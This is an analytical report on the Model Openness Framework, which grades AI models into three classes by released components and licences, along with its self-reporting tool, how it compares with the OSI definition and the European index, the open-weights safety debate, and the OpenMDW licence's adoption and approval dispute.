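Other organisations were turning to generative AI at about the same time. The Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of “Open Artificial Intelligence”* (2023) shows that it had begun work on what "open" should mean for AI by that summer. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2023) records that a member of the web standards body proposed a group on generative AI eight days before the Commons launched. The Linux Foundation (2023) announced a conference on open-source generative AI that October. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, told the audience in December that half the organisations it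 had surveyed were already adopting the technology.

Haddad's 2022 report had no generative AI category, which also supports this explanation because it suggests that he was responding to later events rather than following an existing plan. A different director would very likely have started some kind of generative AI group by 2024, but might not have chosen to grade how open models are, which none of the other bodies' early plans included.

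## How does the Model Openness Framework grade a model, and has it worked?

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) sorts AI models into three classes by how many of their parts the developer has released under open licences. It has worked fairly well as a shared checklist. The OSI drew on it while defining open-source AI, and researchers' trouble with its licensing rules helped lead to OpenMDW, a licence that NVIDIA and others now use. But there is little sign that developers release more of their models to earn a better grade.

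### Openwashing

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) introduced the framework in *The Model Openness Framework* to counter openwashing, which means calling a model open or open source when its licence or missing components do not support the claim. The framework is a product of the Generative AI Commons. White is the paper's corresponding author, and Haddad is one of the six co-authors.

They described several problems with licences. Some licences forbid people to train other models on a model's output, or make users negotiate new terms once some condition is met. Some developers fine-tune a model that has a restrictive licence and then release the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no legal right to do. Many others provide no licence. A study that White and colleagues cite found none on about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing both.

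People were also using "open" to mean two different things, so White and colleagues gave each its own term. Completeness is how many of the components from a model's development the developer releases. Openness is whether the licences on those components allow unrestricted use. A component is either open or not, so only completeness comes in degrees, and releasing more components can't make up for a restrictive licence.

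### The three classes

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) condensed the paper into a set of requirements that December. Class III is the lowest and Class I the highest. Each class requires the components listed for it below, plus those of any lower class.

| Class | Code | Data | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture | Final parameters; sample outputs (optional) | Technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card |
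| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; supporting libraries and tools | Evaluation data | None |
| I, Open Science | Data preprocessing code | Datasets; intermediate parameters; metadata (optional) | Research paper |
| Usual licences | Any OSI-approved licence | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; other open data licences accepted | CC BY 4.0 preferred; other open content licences accepted |

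The architecture is the code that defines the neural network, and inference code runs the finished model. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card does the same for a dataset. Intermediate parameters are snapshots the developer saves during training.

A company can use, fine-tune and sell a Class III model. Class II adds what outsiders need to understand the training process and rerun the developer's tests. With Class I, they can audit the model from end to end and train a similar one, if they can afford the computing power.

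White and colleagues treat parameters as data, so they prefer a data licence for them. Most permissive software licences don't mention data, and they warn that a developer might use that gap to demand royalties once a model became popular. They call this a legally untested grey area. For parameters, the specification still accepts OSI-approved software licences, which many developers already use.

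A Class I developer must provide the training data but can do so under any licence, or none. This is probably because training data often includes other people's copyrighted work, which the developer has no power to license. The paper's licence table accepts unlicensed data, as does the specification, but the paper's list of limitations requires an open licence.

The paper and the specification both count 17 components, although the paper's grading instructions mention 16. The licence tables have 16 rows because they combine final and intermediate parameters, which probably explains the difference. The specification drops the paper's condition that alternative licences for data and documents be "permissive". This seems to allow share-alike licences, which require people to release adaptations on the same terms.

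### GPT-J, BLOOM and weights on their own

GPT-J and BLOOM are language models from the research communities EleutherAI and BigScience, respectively. White and colleagues count GPT-J as open because it has the Apache 2.0 licence. They call BLOOM only "source-available" because its OpenRAIL licence restricts how people may use it. The researcher Irene Solaiman had classed both models as open on an earlier scale.

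BLOOM would not reach Class III even if BigScience published every component, unless it also changed the licence. GPT-J's licence alone doesn't earn it a class, because the framework also requires other components.

Suppose a company puts a model's final parameters online under an open licence and releases nothing else. It has supplied one of the six components that Class III requires. It still lacks:

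- the architecture, as code under an OSI-approved licence
- a technical report or research paper
- evaluation results
- a model card
- a data card

The company could fill most of these gaps with documentation. The technical report can include the evaluation results, and the model card can include the data card, so one piece of code and two documents would be enough. The company could keep its training code and training data private.

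### Who supplies the answers?

The Model Openness Tool (MOT) is a public website that applies the framework to particular models. LF AI & Data released a beta version at its AI_dev conference in Paris. The user answers 16 questions, choosing a licence for each component from a menu. If the user leaves a question blank, the tool counts that component as unreleased. It then gives the model a class and shows which components have valid licences, which have invalid ones and which are missing. The developer can copy a badge with the result onto the model's page.

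The foundation does not check the answers before a badge appears. White and colleagues rely on developers to be honest and other people to report mistakes. On the website, users can change only the records they created, but anyone can propose a correction through GitHub, according to the project's guide, *Model Openness Tool*. White and colleagues argue in their paper that false claims will only hurt the developer's reputation. That may work for a famous model, which many people will examine, but an obscure one could keep a false grade for years.

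Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100, gives some reason to worry about self-reporting. *AI Openness* (2026), a report by the British open-technology group OpenUK, says the average score fell from 58 in May 2024, when companies reported on themselves, to 41 in December 2025 "under supervision". But the share of companies willing to report also fell, from 74% to 30%, so closer checking may not explain the whole drop.

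Another objection is that Class III requires no training data, so a developer can earn an "Open Model" badge while withholding the data that most shaped the model. White and colleagues accept that Class III is not enough to reproduce a model or confirm its developer's claims, and say the higher classes exist for that purpose. This is a fair answer for people who know what the classes mean, but someone who sees only the word "open" on a badge could still be misled.

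The MOT also counts components without judging how good they are, so a thin technical report gets the same credit as a thorough one. Le Hors (2026), who co-wrote the paper, defines completeness in *MOT*, the slides for a talk on 18 May, as making each part "thorough, self-contained, and meaningfully usable". A menu of licences cannot measure those qualities. The paper defines completeness only by whether components are available, which is closer to what the tool does. White and colleagues concede that simple classes may miss nuances. But two people grading the same release should usually reach the same grade, which would be harder if they had to judge quality.

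### A grade, a score or a yes-or-no answer

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), finished in October 2024, classifies an AI system as either open source or not. A post on the OSI's forum that month, *The Model Openness Framework*, called the MOF paper the "most cited reference" in the discussion. Volunteers had used the paper to write a checklist of the components that open-source AI needs. The OSI describes the definition's requirements as a bar across the MOF's classes, and warns that the checklist is a learning tool rather than a manual for evaluating systems.

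The OSI's requirements don't match any one MOF class. The OSI requires the code that prepared the training data, which the MOF requires only for Class I. But the OSI makes the model card and evaluation results optional, while the MOF requires both even for Class III. A model could therefore meet the OSI's requirements without earning any MOF class, and a Class II model could fail them because its developer kept the data preparation code private.

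A grade is more useful to a developer who falls short, because it shows what to release next, but a yes-or-no answer is easier to write into a law or a contract. OpenUK prefers to assess models component by component, and says the OSAID failed to win wide support. By its count, 25 organisations and 170 individuals had endorsed the definition, and many of them had helped write it. It also counted five models that had passed the OSI's validation.

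Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) run the European Open Source AI Index, which scores models on 15 features covering availability, documentation and access. The index rates each feature as open, partly open or closed and shows the evidence for each rating. This makes its scores easier to check than a developer's answers in the MOT, though someone has to gather the evidence for every model.

A model's rating depends heavily on the method used. BLOOM ranked third among more than 100 models on the European index in August 2026, because BigScience released and documented so much of it. But it isn't open under the MOF, because its licence restricts how it can be used. A company's lawyer has good reason to follow the MOF here, since those restrictions could affect what the company sells. A researcher who wants to know how BigScience built the model will learn more from the European index. RWKV,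 the Commons' first technical project, ranks low on that index, below Meta's Llama 3.1.

### Does openness make AI safer?

In the abstract for a June 2025 talk in Denver, White (2025) called open-source development "not just beneficial but essential" for safe and equitable AI. White argued that openness lets researchers around the world examine AI systems and help make them robust and consistent with human values. One of White's examples is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an awkward choice because OpenAI held back the full model for months in 2019 over fears of misuse.

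The MOF paper acknowledges the main objection, that a developer can't recall released weights or monitor what people do with them. White and colleagues list disinformation, illegal content and security weaknesses among the risks of open models. They cite a review that found the benefits outweigh the risks, but still describe balancing the two as a critical challenge.

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) admits this too and adds that modified copies can be hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It cites a recent attack on Hugging Face, in which the defenders could not use closed models to respond and relied on open ones.

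That benefit does not solve the problem of recall. When maintainers fix a flaw in open-source software, most users want the new version, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

White's argument is also much stronger for Class I than for Class III (Open Model). A developer loses control of the weights at Class III, but outsiders don't get the training data until Class I. Class III therefore carries most of the risk of openness while offering the least of the transparency that is meant to justify it.

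An MOF grade doesn't show whether releasing a model was wise. White and colleagues leave safety and red teaming out of the framework, and the Commons covers safety separately in its Responsible Generative AI Framework. The MOF's licence rule also discourages one way of limiting harm. BLOOM doesn't qualify for any class because its OpenRAIL licence restricts certain uses. Such restrictions are hard to enforce against people who ignore licences, so the loss to safety may be small.

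### OpenMDW

Some academic researchers who wanted to follow the MOF's licensing rules had trouble working out which licence to put on each part of a release, and asked for one that covered everything, according to *For Approval* by Dolan (2026), the Linux Foundation's senior vice president for legal matters. A broader problem was that the common open-source licences were written for software and covered little about parameters, data or a model's output.

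The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation released OpenMDW in 2025 to fill that gap. This permissive licence covers a model's code, data, documentation and weights together. Users can do what they like with the material under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. If they pass it on, they have to include the licence and any notices of origin, but LF AI & Data points out that they do not have to share their own changes on the same terms. The licence places no conditions on how people use a model's output.

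OpenMDW makes openness simpler but does not make releases more complete. It covers only what a developer chooses to release, so a company can apply it to a set of weights and keep everything else private.

The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May. Under version 1.0, users lost their rights if they sued over patents in the model. The new version extends this to copyright suits. For example, a novelist who sued because a model infringed the copyright in a book would lose the right to use that model, unless the suit responded to one the other side had brought first.

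Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the OSI for approval on 13 August 2026, and the copyright clause soon drew objections. Phipps (2026) replied that there was still no evidence of any OSI-approved licence in which a copyright claim ends a user's rights. Dolan answered that some of the objections were about what open-source licences ought to do, and belonged in a debate about changing the OSI's rules. A critic in the same thread, *For Approval*, noted that the OSI's past approval of similar terms does not oblige it to approve new ones. The argument was still under way on 25 August.

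The OSI's decision matters for the MOF because the 2024 specification accepts only OSI-approved licences for code. Read literally, that rule would keep a model released entirely under OpenMDW from qualifying even for Class III until the OSI approved the licence, although the Linux Foundation created OpenMDW partly to help people follow the MOF. LF AI & Data could fix this by adding OpenMDW to its list of accepted licences.

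### Who uses the framework and the licence?

There are better figures for OpenMDW than for the MOF. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own blog, reports 48 groups of model releases from 12 publishers by the end of August, excluding copies and conversions made by other people. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48, so the licence's growth depends heavily on one company. Other users include ByteDance, IBM and the coding-model company Poolside.

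NVIDIA lists weights, data, training recipes and evaluations for its Nemotron 3 and Cosmos 3 models under OpenMDW 1.1. It argues that a model people can download but not reproduce is "just a licensed black box", an argument close to White's case for completeness. NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T robotics models still appear under other licences, although the company promised in May to use OpenMDW for future releases in that family.

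The MOF has only a weak link to government. In August 2026 the US Department of Energy chose Arcee AI, which had moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, to help build an open-weight model for scientific research. The blog post says that the department plans an open release, but does not say that it has chosen OpenMDW or will seek an MOF grade. According to OpenUK, the digital ministers of the G7 countries have agreed that the meaning of "open source AI" is still in dispute. OpenUK expects work on definitions to continue into 2027 and thinks this work might consider component-by-component methods such as the MOF.

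The MOF has gained some standing among researchers. A later version of the paper, also called *The Model Openness Framework*, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. In July 2026, OpenUK named the framework as one of three examples of an approach that is "likely" better than a single definition. OpenUK counted 123 models on the European index but did not say how many the MOT had graded.

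Le Hors's slides from May 2026 don't give a total either. They present the MOF as one of the Commons' two main achievements, but list the group's current work as agents, physical AI and responsible AI. The tool was still running, and Le Hors demonstrated it at the talk. The talk would have been a natural place to show that developers had begun to compete for Class I badges, if they had.
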